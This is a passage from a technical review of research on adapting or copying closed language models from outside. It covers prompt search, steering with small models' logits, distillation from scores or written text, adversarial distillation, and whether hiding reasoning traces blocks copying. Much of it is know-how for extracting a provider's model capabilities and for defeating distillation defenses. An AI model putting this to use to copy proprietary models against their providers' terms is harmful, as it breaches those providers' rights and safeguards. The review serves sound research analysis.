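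Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. On the open model Qwen3 8B, reinforcement learning with 24,000 rollouts (complete attempts at a task) raised the average score from 45.2 to 48.9. GEPA raised it to 54.9 with between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per task. Reinforcement learning scored higher only on competition mathematics, 38 to 32. A longer reinforcement learning run might have outscored GEPA; the researchers say recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts.

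Several other methods work similarly. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) shows the rewriting model successes as well as failures, so that fixing one error is less likely to break something that already worked. *ExecTune* (2026) notes that these methods are all limited because a single fixed prompt may not suit changing tasks or different users. A single set of fine-tuned weights has the same limit.

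### How much log-probabilities add

| Study | Model and tasks | Score | Search budget | Average before and after | Would a commercial API do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | RoBERTa-large, 7 classification tasks | Logits of label words | 8,000 calls, each on the whole training set | 62.6 to 73.0 | No, the inputs are vectors |
| Diao and colleagues | GPT-3 Davinci, 11 classification tasks | Loss on the right label | Up to 8,000 calls | 44.0 to 55.0 | Yes, if it returns log-probabilities |
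| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, 23 reasoning tasks | Loss on a full known answer | Up to 20 rounds of 12 new prompts | 75.2 to 80.6 | It takes the prompts but rarely returns the scores |
| Agrawal and colleagues | GPT-4.1 Mini, 6 mixed tasks | Grades and written feedback | 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts per task in the Qwen3 8B runs | 53.0 to 65.2 | Yes, with text alone |

The gains in the table can't be compared with each other because the models, tasks and starting prompts all differ. Two experiments test the value of log-probabilities more directly, but their results seem to conflict.

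Sun and colleagues ran the same search with different scores, and it worked much better with a loss computed from the logits than with accuracy. With few training examples, most small changes to a prompt do not change any of the model's answers. Accuracy then stays the same and cannot guide the search, while the loss still changes slightly.

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowPO*, came to the opposite conclusion. They trained a small model to write prompts and considered rewarding it with the log-probability of the right answers. They first tested this score on 1,000 sampled prompts for six classification tasks. On all six, the number of correct training answers predicted accuracy on new examples better than the log-probability did. They therefore used the number of correct answers as the reward, and on Gemma-7B their prompts averaged 78.7, against 65.2 for handwritten prompts and 75.2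 for GEPA.

The loss can favor a prompt that gets fewer answers right. Suppose there are two training questions with two possible labels each. Under prompt A, the model gives the right labels probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45, so it gets one question right, and the total loss is 0.85. Under prompt B, it gives both right labels a probability of 0.55, so it gets both questions right, but the total loss is 1.20. A search that follows the loss would choose A because the loss rewards extra confidence in an answer that was already correct.

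The two findings are consistent if the size of the search step matters. Sun and colleagues searched a space of vectors in small steps, so they needed a score that responds to tiny changes. Cho and colleagues compared whole prompts that differed a good deal, so accuracy varied enough to rank them. Since a commercial API accepts only text, an outsider is usually in Cho and colleagues' position.

Log-probabilities could still save an outsider money by shortening the checks on candidate prompts when the answer is a single label. GEPA used most of its rollouts to check candidate prompts against validation tasks, not to find improvements. Log-probabilities help less with long answers, because a correct reply may use different words from the reference. They also help less when the model reasons before answering, because the probability of the final answer then depends on that reasoning.

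An outsider may be able to tune prompts for a closed model mostly on a different model. Agrawal and colleagues tuned prompts entirely on Qwen3 8B and then used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score rose by 9.0 points, about three-quarters of the gain from tuning on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. A provider can slow some prompt searches by withholding log-probabilities, but it can't control a search that runs on someone else's model.

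## Experiments on steering a closed model with a smaller one

Even with a tuned prompt, the closed model alone determines each word. Output steering lets the outsider adjust the word choice at each position. Researchers have mostly taken these adjustments from a small open model that they can fine-tune.

### Borrowing the change from a small model

The outsider keeps two versions of the small model, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. At each position both versions and the large model read the same text, and the outsider computes for every token

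steered logit = large model's logit + (tuned small model's logit − untuned small model's logit)

In terms of probabilities, this is

steered p ∝ large model's p × (tuned small model's p / untuned small model's p)

In the earlier three-token example, the closed model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The small model gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 before tuning and 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 after, so tuning multiplied its probabilities by 0.5, 2 and 1. Applying the same ratios to the closed model's probabilities gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the same result as the hand-picked biases. The result still depends on the closed model's original probabilities. If those had been 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09, the same ratios would have raised B only to about 0.04, after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

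The formula comes from *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which also multiplies the small model's change by a strength setting. An outsider using the formula in place of fine-tuning cannot see how fine-tuning would change the large model's logits, so they add the small model's change instead. This works only to the extent that fine-tuning changes both models' logits in the same way.

The guess is least reliable for rare tokens. If tuning raises a token's probability in the small model from one in a million to one in a thousand, the rule multiplies the large model's probability by 1,000, even though both of the small model's figures may be mostly noise. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, tried ignoring the adjustment for unlikely tokens. A mild cutoff lowered factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289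 per prompt, and stricter cutoffs raised them to about 0.35, so the problem was small in their tests.

### Open models treated as closed

Nearly all the evidence comes from open models whose weights the researchers chose not to change. The researchers could read every score at every position, which few customers of a closed model can do.

Ormazabal, Artetxe and Agirre (2023), in *CombLM*, fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on Amazon reviews, company emails or court opinions, and combined it with OPT-30B, which is 23 times as large. They took a weighted average of the two models' probabilities instead of using the ratio rule. In their most reliable version, a small network set the weights based on each model's confidence. In all three domains, the tuned small model had lower perplexity than OPT-30B (perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better),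 and the combination's was 2% to 9% lower still. On Amazon reviews, OPT-30B scored 20.4, the tuned small model 17.0 and the combination 15.5. The main results don't include a fine-tuned OPT-30B, so they don't show how much of the gap between OPT-30B and a fine-tuned version of it the method closed.

Mitchell and colleagues used the ratio rule on the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families, steering models of 65 to 180 billion parameters with models of 7 billion. They called this emulated fine-tuning. On a scale where the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1, the steered model reached nearly 0.7 for factual accuracy and gained less in helpfulness. The scores came from GPT-4, whose grades matched human raters' judgments only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error, although the researchers judged GPT-4 correct in 77% of the disputed cases they checked.

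At most positions, the steered distribution was close to that of the small tuned model alone. It differed sharply at only a few, such as the calorie figure in an answer about a cup of cauliflower. The large model affected the output mainly where the answer needed a fact.

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes proxy-tuning, the best-known version of this method. The researchers used the 7B chat version of Llama 2 and its untuned counterpart to steer the untuned 13B and 70B models. Averaged over five measures of instruction-following, arithmetic, toxicity and truthfulness, steering narrowed the gap between the untuned model and its official chat version by 91% at 13B and 88% at 70B.

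Results varied widely around these averages. At 70B, steering closed about half the gap on school mathematics problems, while the steered model beat the official chat version on open-ended questions that invite false answers. The untuned models also started from extremely low scores, because an untuned model hardly responds to instructions at all. By the same measure, the 7B chat model alone closes about 87% of the gap to the 13B chat model and 76% of the gap to the 70B one. Steering the larger models therefore closed about 4 and 12 percentage points more of the gap, respectively, than the small chat model the outsider already had.

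The small tuned model is the fairer baseline for the other experiments too, because an outsider has to build or find one before steering the closed model.

| Study and task | Large model alone | Small tuned model alone | Large model steered | Large model fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, trivia questions, Llama 2 70B | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, school mathematics with a task-specific small model, Llama 2 70B | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |
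| Liu and colleagues, writing Python functions, Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, six reasoning benchmarks, Qwen2.5-32B | 35.0 | 33.1 | 42.5 | 60.2 |
| Xie and colleagues, 11 classification and question tasks, Llama 2 13B | 55.9 | 85.3 | 86.9 | 88.6 |

On trivia, where the large model has learned more facts, steering achieved almost all the improvement that fine-tuning would have given. On one coding benchmark, the steered model did little better than the small model, and on a second, the steered 70B model scored lower than the small one, 50.6 to 53.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining adds little once a small model has specialized in code.

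The reasoning result in the table comes from *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025). A 1.5B model trained to write long reasoning steered a 32B model that had no such training. Neither model was strong alone, so the 7.5-point gain over the better one is evidence that the two contributed different things. But the gain was only 45% of the gap to a 32B model fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples, and 30% of the gap to one fine-tuned on 800,000.

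### Training the small model with the large one in view

In proxy-tuning, the small model learns its task without any information about the large model it will later steer. It may therefore learn to correct mistakes the large model does not make and miss the ones it does. *CPT* (2024) addresses this with consistent proxy tuning, which adds the large model's scores to the small model's during training so that the small model learns the corrections the combination still needs.

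*Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea without the untuned small model. The method trains a reweighting model to produce a factor for each token, multiplies the closed model's probabilities by those factors, and rescales the results. On a task of writing sentences from given words, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for overlap with reference texts (BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.064 to 0.267. Putting three worked examples in the prompt instead left the score at 0.064, and a small model trained on the same data scored 0.075 alone. On another benchmark, the method raised the score only from 0.323 to 0.369, while prompting with three worked examples alone gave 0.353.

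Training this way takes many queries, because the large model has to score every training example. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid most of these queries in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*. They queried the large model for scores on about 1% of the training examples, chosen so that none closely resembled another. They then used these scores to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for a new input from similar inputs and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. While training the small model, they used the Gaussian process's predictions in place of the large model's scores for the remaining examples, and queried the large model only where the uncertainty was high.

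Xie and colleagues tested this on 11 datasets with short fixed answers, such as "yes" or an option letter. With Llama 2 7B steering Llama 2 13B, average accuracy rose from 55.9% to 86.9%, compared with 86.4% for consistent proxy tuning and 84.9% for plain proxy-tuning. The new method queried the large model on an average of 1.38% of the training examples, with totals ranging from 6 calls on the smallest dataset to about 5,000 on one of the largest.

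The 31-point rise is weak evidence for steering, because the fine-tuned 7B model scored 85.3% on its own. Adding the large model raised that by about 1.5 points. The large model was also less than twice the size of the 7B model, so it could add less knowledge than a commercial flagship would.

The method also needed puzzlingly few calls to the large model. On a grammar dataset with 8,551 training examples, it still worked well when the Gaussian process was fitted to the large model's scores on just two. Xie and colleagues suggest that the process captures the broad structure of the large model's answers and that its errors keep the small model from overfitting. If so, part of the benefit may come from these errors rather than from information from the large model. On six harder datasets, however, the method clearly beat plain proxy-tuning, 73.5% to 69.3%.

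### One fixed adjustment for every position

Logit bias, which the provider applies, could let an outsider adapt the closed model without running small models alongside it. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one fixed set of biases can achieve.

The researchers sampled and graded a model's answers, then estimated for each token how often an answer would be correct if that token appeared at a random position. After some smoothing, they used the logarithm of that estimate as the token's bias. This method requires only the answers' text, their grades and the probability of each token the model wrote.

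Cohen and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 30.3% to 33.1% by applying fixed biases to the tokens in its vocabulary. Fine-tuning raised accuracy more. The biases mostly favored mathematical formatting, digits and ways of ending an answer, and discouraged restating the question or turning the answer into a lesson. Because the biases are the same for every problem, they cannot select the theorem a particular problem needs. The experiment used open models and biases covering about 128,000 tokens, so it does not establish that a commercial service would accept that many biases.

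### Three tests on commercial models

*DExperts* (2021) introduced the formula and first tested it on a closed model, steering OpenAI's GPT-3 Ada away from toxic text. It used the top 100 log-probabilities, which the GPT-3 service then returned at each step, and small versions of GPT-2 tuned on toxic and non-toxic comments. An automatic classifier judged 25 continuations of each harmless prompt. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% to 11%, about the same as when steering GPT-2 with full access. The top 100 scores were enough for this purpose, but avoiding toxic words is an easy case for a truncated list because the model usually has a harmless alternative among its top choices.

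By the time Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, the service returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also could not continue a partly written reply, so they could steer only a single token. They adjusted the probabilities of the letters A to D on 3,531 multiple-choice questions about recent news. The small model was Llama 2 7B, further trained on articles they retrieved for those questions.

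GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. The gain is statistically solid and, notably, came from a small model that scored only 37.2%. But 2.3 points is a small improvement for training with articles chosen to contain the answers. The reported results do not include the obvious alternative of putting those articles in GPT-3.5's prompt.

Xie and colleagues ran the most recent test, on Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, again using the top five log-probabilities. The task was to decide whether one statement follows from another. Training took 31 calls to Qwen-Plus for 2,490 examples, and each test question took one more. Qwen-Plus alone got 250 of the 275 test questions right, and 252 with ten worked examples in its prompt. Steering it with a tuned Qwen3-14B raised the count to 257, but the tuned model got 254 right by itself.

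The steered model's margins of three questions over the small model and seven over Qwen-Plus alone could easily be chance. The result with Qwen3-8B is slightly stronger evidence that combining the models helps, because the tuned 8B model got 241 questions right and the pair got 254. With the two smallest helpers, steering gained one question. None of the three tests compared the steered model with a fine-tuned version of the same commercial model, so the share of the gap that steering closed is unknown.

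### What the closed model has to allow

An outsider given a top-K list of scores can reliably adjust only the tokens on that list. When Liu and colleagues steered Llama 2 towards a strict answer format, more than 99.7% of its solutions marked the final answer with a string it would otherwise have been very unlikely to write. A top-five list would probably have left that string out, though five scores are usually enough for a yes-or-no question.

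The models' vocabularies also have to match, because the outsider adds scores token by token. Closed models often have public vocabularies, as Liu and colleagues point out, but a suitable small model may use a different one. Zhang and colleagues matched each token to the most similarly spelled token in the other vocabulary. Their Qwen-based helper improved models from three other families, one of them by 26 percentage points on a mathematics test. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids the mismatch by converting every model's predictions into next-byte predictions, and reports that a pair of OLMo2-1B models steered Llama-3.1-8B. These workarounds have so far used open models with full scores.

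To steer an answer longer than one token, the outsider also needs to see the closed model's scores for each next token, choose one, and have the model continue from that choice. If each token takes a separate request, a 500-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt takes 500 requests and about 625,000 input tokens, compared with one request and 1,000 input tokens for an ordinary reply. The delay from making so many requests might be a bigger obstacle than their cost.

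Finally, the model must not use hidden reasoning before it answers. If it does, the outsider can't start steering until the answer is largely settled. If the model then gives answer A a probability of 0.999 and answer B 0.001, halving A's probability and doubling B's still leaves A at 0.996 after renormalizing. Zhang and colleagues could steer a model's reasoning only because they controlled every token of it.

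GPT-3 Ada, in 2021, was the only commercial model in these experiments that met all four conditions for more than one token. OpenAI now provides top-20 lists for some models, which can be enough to steer a one-token answer, as five scores were on Qwen-Plus. Hiranandani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that commercial models did not provide full scores and argued that they should. Newer reasoning models seem the least suited to steering, and no experiment here has steered one.

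## Experiments on training a copy from scores or from text

An outsider needs only a collection of a closed model's output to train a copy, whereas steering the model requires its scores for every token it generates. The collected output can be full scores, top-K scores or plain text. Each calls for a different training loss, and the losses differ even at a single token position.

### One position, three losses

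Suppose the teacher gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as in the earlier examples, and a half-trained student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With full-logit access, the outsider minimizes the KL divergence between the two distributions. The gradient with respect to the student's logits is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's:

(0.4, 0.4, 0.2) − (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) = (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1)

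Training moves each logit against its gradient, so A's logit goes up and the other two go down, as they should.

With top-2 access, the usual approach is to rescale each model's probabilities for A and B to sum to 1, then compute the KL divergence on those two tokens alone. The teacher's probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33, the student's become 0.5 and 0.5, and the gradient is (−0.17, 0.17, 0). Training still raises A's logit and lowers B's, but it doesn't correct C's, even though the student makes C twice as likely as the teacher does.

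With text-only access, the outsider sees one sampled token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the student's probability for it. If the teacher wrote A, the gradient is (−0.6, 0.4, 0.2). If it wrote B, the gradient is (0.4, −0.6, 0.2), and the student lowers its probability for A when it should raise it. The same error occurs when the teacher writes C, so four draws in ten move A in the wrong direction. Averaged over many draws, however, the gradient is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), the same as with full scores.

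The top-2 loss has no such noise from sampling, but it never corrects C, however much data the outsider collects.

### What the top-K loss leaves out

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, proved that the same thing happens with any vocabulary and any K. The full gradient equals the top-K gradient plus a term for the hidden tail, which training on the top-K loss never computes. In the toy case, a student that gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 would have a top-2 loss of zero, because A is still twice as likely as B. But it would write C seven times as often as the teacher does, and its KL divergence from the teacher would be 0.79 nats. The rescaling causes this more than the API does, because a customer who sees normalized log-probabilities knows that the hidden tail mass is 0.1, and the rescaled loss discards that number.

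Zero gradient allows the tail to drift but does not force it to, and in one experiment the student's tail did drift. Khanbayov and Kurban trained Llama-3.2-1B only on the top 256 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B at each position. The average difference between the two models' tail masses grew from 0.028 to 0.057 over 500 steps, while for a student trained on the full distribution it fell slightly, to 0.026. The top-256 student ended up giving 7.8% of its probability to tokens outside the teacher's list, compared with the teacher's 2.2%. Because the student's weights affect the scores of all tokens, training on the visible tokens also changes the hidden ones, and the loss does not correct those changes.

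Most practical training methods add an ordinary text loss, which counts every token in the training text whether or not it was on the teacher's list. When Khanbayov and Kurban did this, the gap shrank to about a quarter of its original size.

It is less clear how much truncation affects the finished student. Khanbayov and Kurban cite five studies from 2025 and 2026 that found it harmless or even beneficial. But Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found that results were 0.11 nats worse with the top 128 tokens, and Zaidi and colleagues (2025) found that truncation made students' probabilities a worse guide to how often they were right. Shen and colleagues (2026) found that in tool use, where a model calls other programs, a short list could hold 99.99% of the probability and still miss tokens that decided what the model did. In Khanbayov and Kurban's own runs on fixed text, truncation had an effect,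 but the choice of teacher and student mattered more. They also tried to use their theory to predict which published studies would report harm, but failed.

Khanbayov and Kurban also work out how many scores would be enough if the outsider knew more about the model, which the bounds of Nie and colleagues leave open. A model computes each logit as wᵢ · h + cᵢ. If the outsider knows the w's and c's, which make up the output layer, only the d numbers in h are unknown at each position. Comparing k visible scores with each other gives k − 1 equations, so d + 1 scores are enough to find h and calculate all the other scores. For Qwen3-1.7B, d is 2,048, so 2,049 of the 151,936 scores should determine the rest. Khanbayov and Kurban tested seven open models and recovered the full distribution almost exactly from d + 1 scores on each. The published distillation recipes they surveyed use between 10 and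 128 scores, and the threshold for the teacher models involved is at least 14 times higher. OpenAI's limit of 20 scores is also far below the threshold, and a closed model's output layer is not public.

### How much skill the student picks up

Nie and colleagues measured skill as well as probabilities. The teacher was their fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B. Training on 7,473 school mathematics problems with worked solutions had raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6% on a test of 500 problems. The students started from the untuned Qwen3-0.6B, and the researchers trained each kind of student three times with different random seeds. They then calculated what share of the teacher's 40.6-point gain each student had acquired. For example, a student that reached 26.9% had gained 22.9 points, or 56% of the teacher's gain.

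| What the student trained on | Test accuracy | Share of the teacher's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, no teacher | 7.4% | 8% |
| Mathematics questions with the teacher's top-K scores | 8.8% | 12% |
| Mathematics questions with the teacher's full logits | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 solutions written by the teacher | 43.0% | 96% |
| The teacher's solutions and logits, with Wikipedia text added | 45.7% | 103% |

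The top-K students recovered 12%, but a student that trained on Wikipedia articles without any teacher recovered 8%, presumably because almost any further training made the base model a little better at the test. The top-K students solved 44 of the 500 problems on average, and the students without a teacher solved 37. One of the three top-K runs solved only 36. On this evidence, top-K scores on the questions taught the student almost nothing about mathematics.

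Much of the reason is that the students in the second and third rows received the teacher's scores only for the questions, never for its solutions. If a question begins "Tom has three boxes of", the scores show which words the teacher rates as likely to come next, but not how it multiplies three by twelve, because it hasn't started solving the problem. The students in the fourth row received 2,000 complete solutions with every step written out. The increase from 56% to 96% therefore compares scores on questions with the text of solutions, and doesn't show whether scores or text would work better for the same solutions.

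Few real customers would be in the position of the top-K students, because a service that returns the top 20 log-probabilities normally returns them with a reply that contains the written solution. Nie and colleagues make a similar point about a customer who asks for scores one token at a time and appends the chosen token each time, which amounts to having the model write the solution. Their 12% result is therefore a limit on only one narrow kind of access.

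The last row of the table is closer to what such a customer has. Students trained on both the solutions and the teacher's logits scored 2.7 points higher than students trained on the solutions alone, or about 13 more problems out of 500. The logits may have caused this gain, but these students also trained on extra Wikipedia text. Students trained on the solutions alone already scored 96%, which left little room to improve, so a harder task would have been a better test.

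### A shared base and an easy skill

The 56% is more surprising than the 12%, because it means students with full logits learned more than half of the teacher's mathematics from questions alone. A likely explanation is that teacher and student began with identical weights. Fine-tuning the teacher changed its weights, which slightly changed its scores for all 151,936 tokens, even in the middle of a question. The easiest way for a student with the same starting weights to reproduce all those small changes may be to change its own weights in much the same way, which would also improve its mathematics. Nie and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they say that using the same architecture for both models probably makes the results an upper bound on what scores for prompts alone would give in practice.

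An outsider copying a commercial model has no student with the same starting weights as that model. Nie and colleagues' closest test to this situation used a teacher of 1.7 billion parameters and a student of 0.6 billion. They tuned the teacher on Wikipedia text and measured how closely the student's distribution matched the teacher's, but not the student's skills. A student trained without the teacher ended 0.559 nats away. Training on full logits reduced this to 0.512, while the two top-K methods did worse than training without the teacher, at 0.597 and 1.454. If skills followed the same pattern, the 56% would fall a good deal for an ordinary outsider.

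The 96% from written solutions also reflects favorable conditions. The student had the same architecture as its teacher, so it was large enough to learn whatever the teacher had learned. The teacher had acquired the skill from a public set of worked problems, which an outsider could have used to train a model without the teacher. No such public set exists for a commercial model's most valuable skills.

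When Nie and colleagues repeated the experiment with short programming problems, the pattern changed. The fine-tuned teacher solved 29.0% of 200 test problems, and the base model solved 2.0%. Students recovered 46% of the gain from top-K scores, 44% from full logits and 100% from programs the teacher had written, which means they solved about 29, 28 and 58 problems respectively. The one-problem difference between top-K scores and full logits is not meaningful, especially since the share recovered from top-K scores varied by about 8 percentage points between seeds.

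So the large advantage of full logits in mathematics did not carry over to a second task. Nie and colleagues suggest that the two skills are stored differently. In their account, mathematics depends on a chain of steps that only a written solution contains, while more of the programming skill can be picked up from prompts. Some of the students' 46% may also have had nothing to do with the teacher. The programming results can't rule this out because, unlike the mathematics results, they don't include a student trained without a teacher.

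### Why a close match need not carry a skill

Nie and colleagues compared each student's mathematics score with how closely it matched the teacher. They measured closeness as the share of the KL divergence that the student removed, relative to the student trained on Wikipedia text without a teacher.

| Students trained on Wikipedia text | KL divergence removed | Share of the teacher's gain |
|---|---|---|
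| Full logits | 97% | 15% |
| Top-K scores, elaborate loss | 60% | 7% |
| Top-K scores, simple loss | −14% | 28% |

The student trained with the simple top-K loss ended up further from the teacher in KL divergence than a student trained without a teacher, yet it learned the most mathematics of the three. Nie and colleagues offer a partial explanation. During the test, every model always wrote its most likely token, so only the top-ranked token affected the score. In a related run, the top choice of the student with the simple loss matched the teacher's at 81% of positions, compared with 76% for the student with the elaborate loss. The simple loss badly distorted the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which greatly increased the KL divergence but didn't affect the test score.

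A student can also match the teacher closely without acquiring its skill. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, five of which are results of calculations. The teacher is certain about all 100. The student matches it perfectly on 95 and gives the right token a probability of 0.9 on the other five. The average KL divergence is 5 × 0.105 / 100, or about 0.005 nats per token, which is an excellent match by most standards. But the grade depends on getting all five results right, and a student that samples its tokens will do so only 59% of the time. The divergence is small because it weights all 100 tokens equally.

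The closeness figures for the students trained on mathematics questions are also hard to interpret. Training on top-K scores removed 98% of the KL divergence and training on full logits removed 99%, although one student learned nearly five times as much as the other. Nie and colleagues measured closeness on Wikipedia text, however, where fine-tuning on mathematics may have changed the teacher very little. The comparison student had trained on Wikipedia text, which probably moved it away from the teacher, so another student could come out as 98% closer mostly because it had not trained on that text. The figures therefore don't show how well the students matched the teacher on mathematics, and the gap between 99% and 56% is less of a paradox than it first appears.

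The same data also cast doubt on 12% as an estimate of what top-K scores can do. The simple loss recovered 28% from encyclopedia articles, more than twice what the top-K students got from mathematics questions. Encyclopedia articles are probably not better material for learning arithmetic. The difference may instead come from the two groups' use of different versions of the top-K loss. If so, the result depends heavily on details that an outsider can choose.

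### What scores add to the same text

In some runs, Nie and colleagues trained students on the same Wikipedia text with and without a teacher's scores, which isolates the effect of the scores. With a Llama teacher of 1 billion parameters, the student trained without scores ended 0.647 nats from the teacher. Top-20 scores with the elaborate loss reduced this to 0.296, and full logits reduced it to 0.148. For a 3-billion-parameter teacher, the corresponding figures were 0.564, 0.336 and 0.225. Scores therefore helped the student match the teacher, and full logits helped more than top-20 scores. In the mathematics experiment, however, full logits on Wikipedia text raised test accuracy only from 7.4% to 10.2%.

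AI companies can use any output of their own models, so their choices also offer evidence about which outputs are useful for training. Storing all of Qwen3-8B's scores takes about 304 kilobytes per token of text, or 304 terabytes for a billion tokens, which is one reason so many recipes keep only a short list. Khanbayov and Kurban report that the Chinese company DeepSeek instead stores h, the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits, and recomputes the full scores during training. For Qwen3-8B, h takes only 8 kilobytes per token. DeepSeek probably considers the full scores better for training than a short list or plain text, since it would otherwise have little reason to take these extra steps.

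But DeepSeek also produced one of the best-known examples of copying from text alone. It made the smaller versions of its reasoning model R1 by ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen and Llama models on R1's written reasoning, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)*. DeepSeek had R1's full scores but did not need them for this. One practical reason may be that Qwen and Llama divide text into different tokens from R1, so their scores do not line up with R1's.

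### Text-only methods beyond imitation

When a student model is fine-tuned on a teacher's replies, it only practices continuing text that the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes, which it never saw in training. A company that owns the teacher can fix this with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes text and the teacher scores each token. An outsider usually cannot do this with a closed model, because few services will score text that the customer supplies.

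Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research found a substitute, which they call generative adversarial distillation, that gives the student feedback on its own writing using only the teacher's text, without its scores. The student and the teacher answer the same prompts. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell their answers apart, and the student gets a reward when the discriminator rates its answer as resembling the teacher's. As the student improves, the discriminator learns to detect subtler differences, so its ratings remain useful as a training signal.

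Baseten's *Distillation without the dark* describes a replication with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the teacher and Qwen3-4B as the student, on eight H200 chips, few enough to fit in a single server. Baseten sells the training service it used, so it has a reason to present the method favorably. The method's main risk is that a discriminator can learn to recognize a teacher's tone and layout more easily than its accuracy, so a student can earn rewards for sounding right. An outsider can measure this directly in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to detect on open-ended questions.

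Nie and colleagues' student models learned far more from the teacher's solutions than from its scores on questions. With this method, an outsider can also get some of the benefit of on-policy training without scores. Withholding log-probabilities therefore does little to protect a skill that shows in the model's writing. Whether outsiders can see what the model writes before its answer may matter more.

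### Full and summarized reasoning

How much a provider gains by summarizing the reasoning trace depends on which parts of the text a student model needs. In *Distilling the Essence*, a study of how to make training more efficient, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) trained students on only the first half of each text. These students kept on average about 91% of the mathematics performance of students trained on the whole text, while training time and memory use fell by about half.

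This suggests that the early part of a solution, where the model sets up the problem and picks an approach, teaches the student more than the later part does. However, the 91% is a share of the final score, which includes what the student could already do. If a student scored 60% before training and 80% after training on full texts, 91% of the final score would be about 73%, and the student would have kept only 64% of the gain. Chen and colleagues' students also saw the exact wording of the first half, whereas a summary covers the whole solution but leaves out the exact steps and usually the failed attempts and corrections.

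In November 2026, OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which includes a cybersecurity argument for protecting exact reasoning traces. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes the test behind that argument. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, some from exact traces and others from high-level summaries. It fine-tuned both groups and then gave them a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. The students trained on exact traces did better.

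The direction of this result is plausible, but O'Shei doesn't give its size, which matters most here. Hiding the trace would be a weak defense if a student trained on summaries reached 95% of the other's performance, but a strong one if it reached only 50%. OpenAI also hides its models' traces and has an interest in showing that this works. O'Shei objects to the practice because users pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

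Two months earlier, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) reported contrary evidence in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that researchers usually test defenses too early, immediately after the student has trained on the teacher's text. A real copier would probably continue with reinforcement learning. When the team added this stage, some defenses that had seemed effective stopped working. Students trained on data that current commercial APIs readily provide improved at reasoning as much as students trained on the full hidden traces. The team concludes that a defense probably fails if its output lets an outsider reconstruct even a rough version of the reasoning.

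One possible reason is that reinforcement learning needs successes to reward. If a student solves a type of problem once in a thousand tries, 16 tries will include a success less than 2% of the time, which leaves the student almost nothing to learn from. If it succeeds once in 20 tries, that chance rises to 56%. Training on imperfect text may be enough to raise the student's success rate from the first level to the second, and the student can then improve further by learning from its own successes.

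OpenAI's students also had some reinforcement learning, but exact traces still gave better results. The two findings may be compatible. OpenAI's second stage was light, and a longer one might have closed more of the gap. The tasks also differed, and a high-level summary may contain less of the reasoning than the data Javaheri and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can easily check results, so exact traces may keep their advantage longer on work that is slow or expensive to grade.

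Javaheri and colleagues' argument also applies to the students that Nie and colleagues trained on scores, because those students were tested right after distillation. Students trained on full logits solved 27% of the problems and those trained on top-K scores solved 9%, so both groups had enough successes for reinforcement learning to build on. Further training might have narrowed the difference between them considerably. It might also have improved the untuned base model, which solved 4%, so a fair test would have to give that model the same training.

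## Experiments with embeddings, reward scores and training losses

A provider can stop returning a language model's log-probabilities and still sell its text. But an embedding model produces no text, and customers pay for the embedding vector itself, so the provider can't protect the model by withholding its output.

### A complete training target in every call

A search system built on embeddings stores one vector for each document and returns the documents whose vectors point in the direction most similar to the query's vector. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which for vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the provider's vector for a sentence is (0.6, 0.8) and a student model's is (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The student's loss is one minus the cosine, or 0.04, and training reduces it by turning the student's vector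 towards the provider's.

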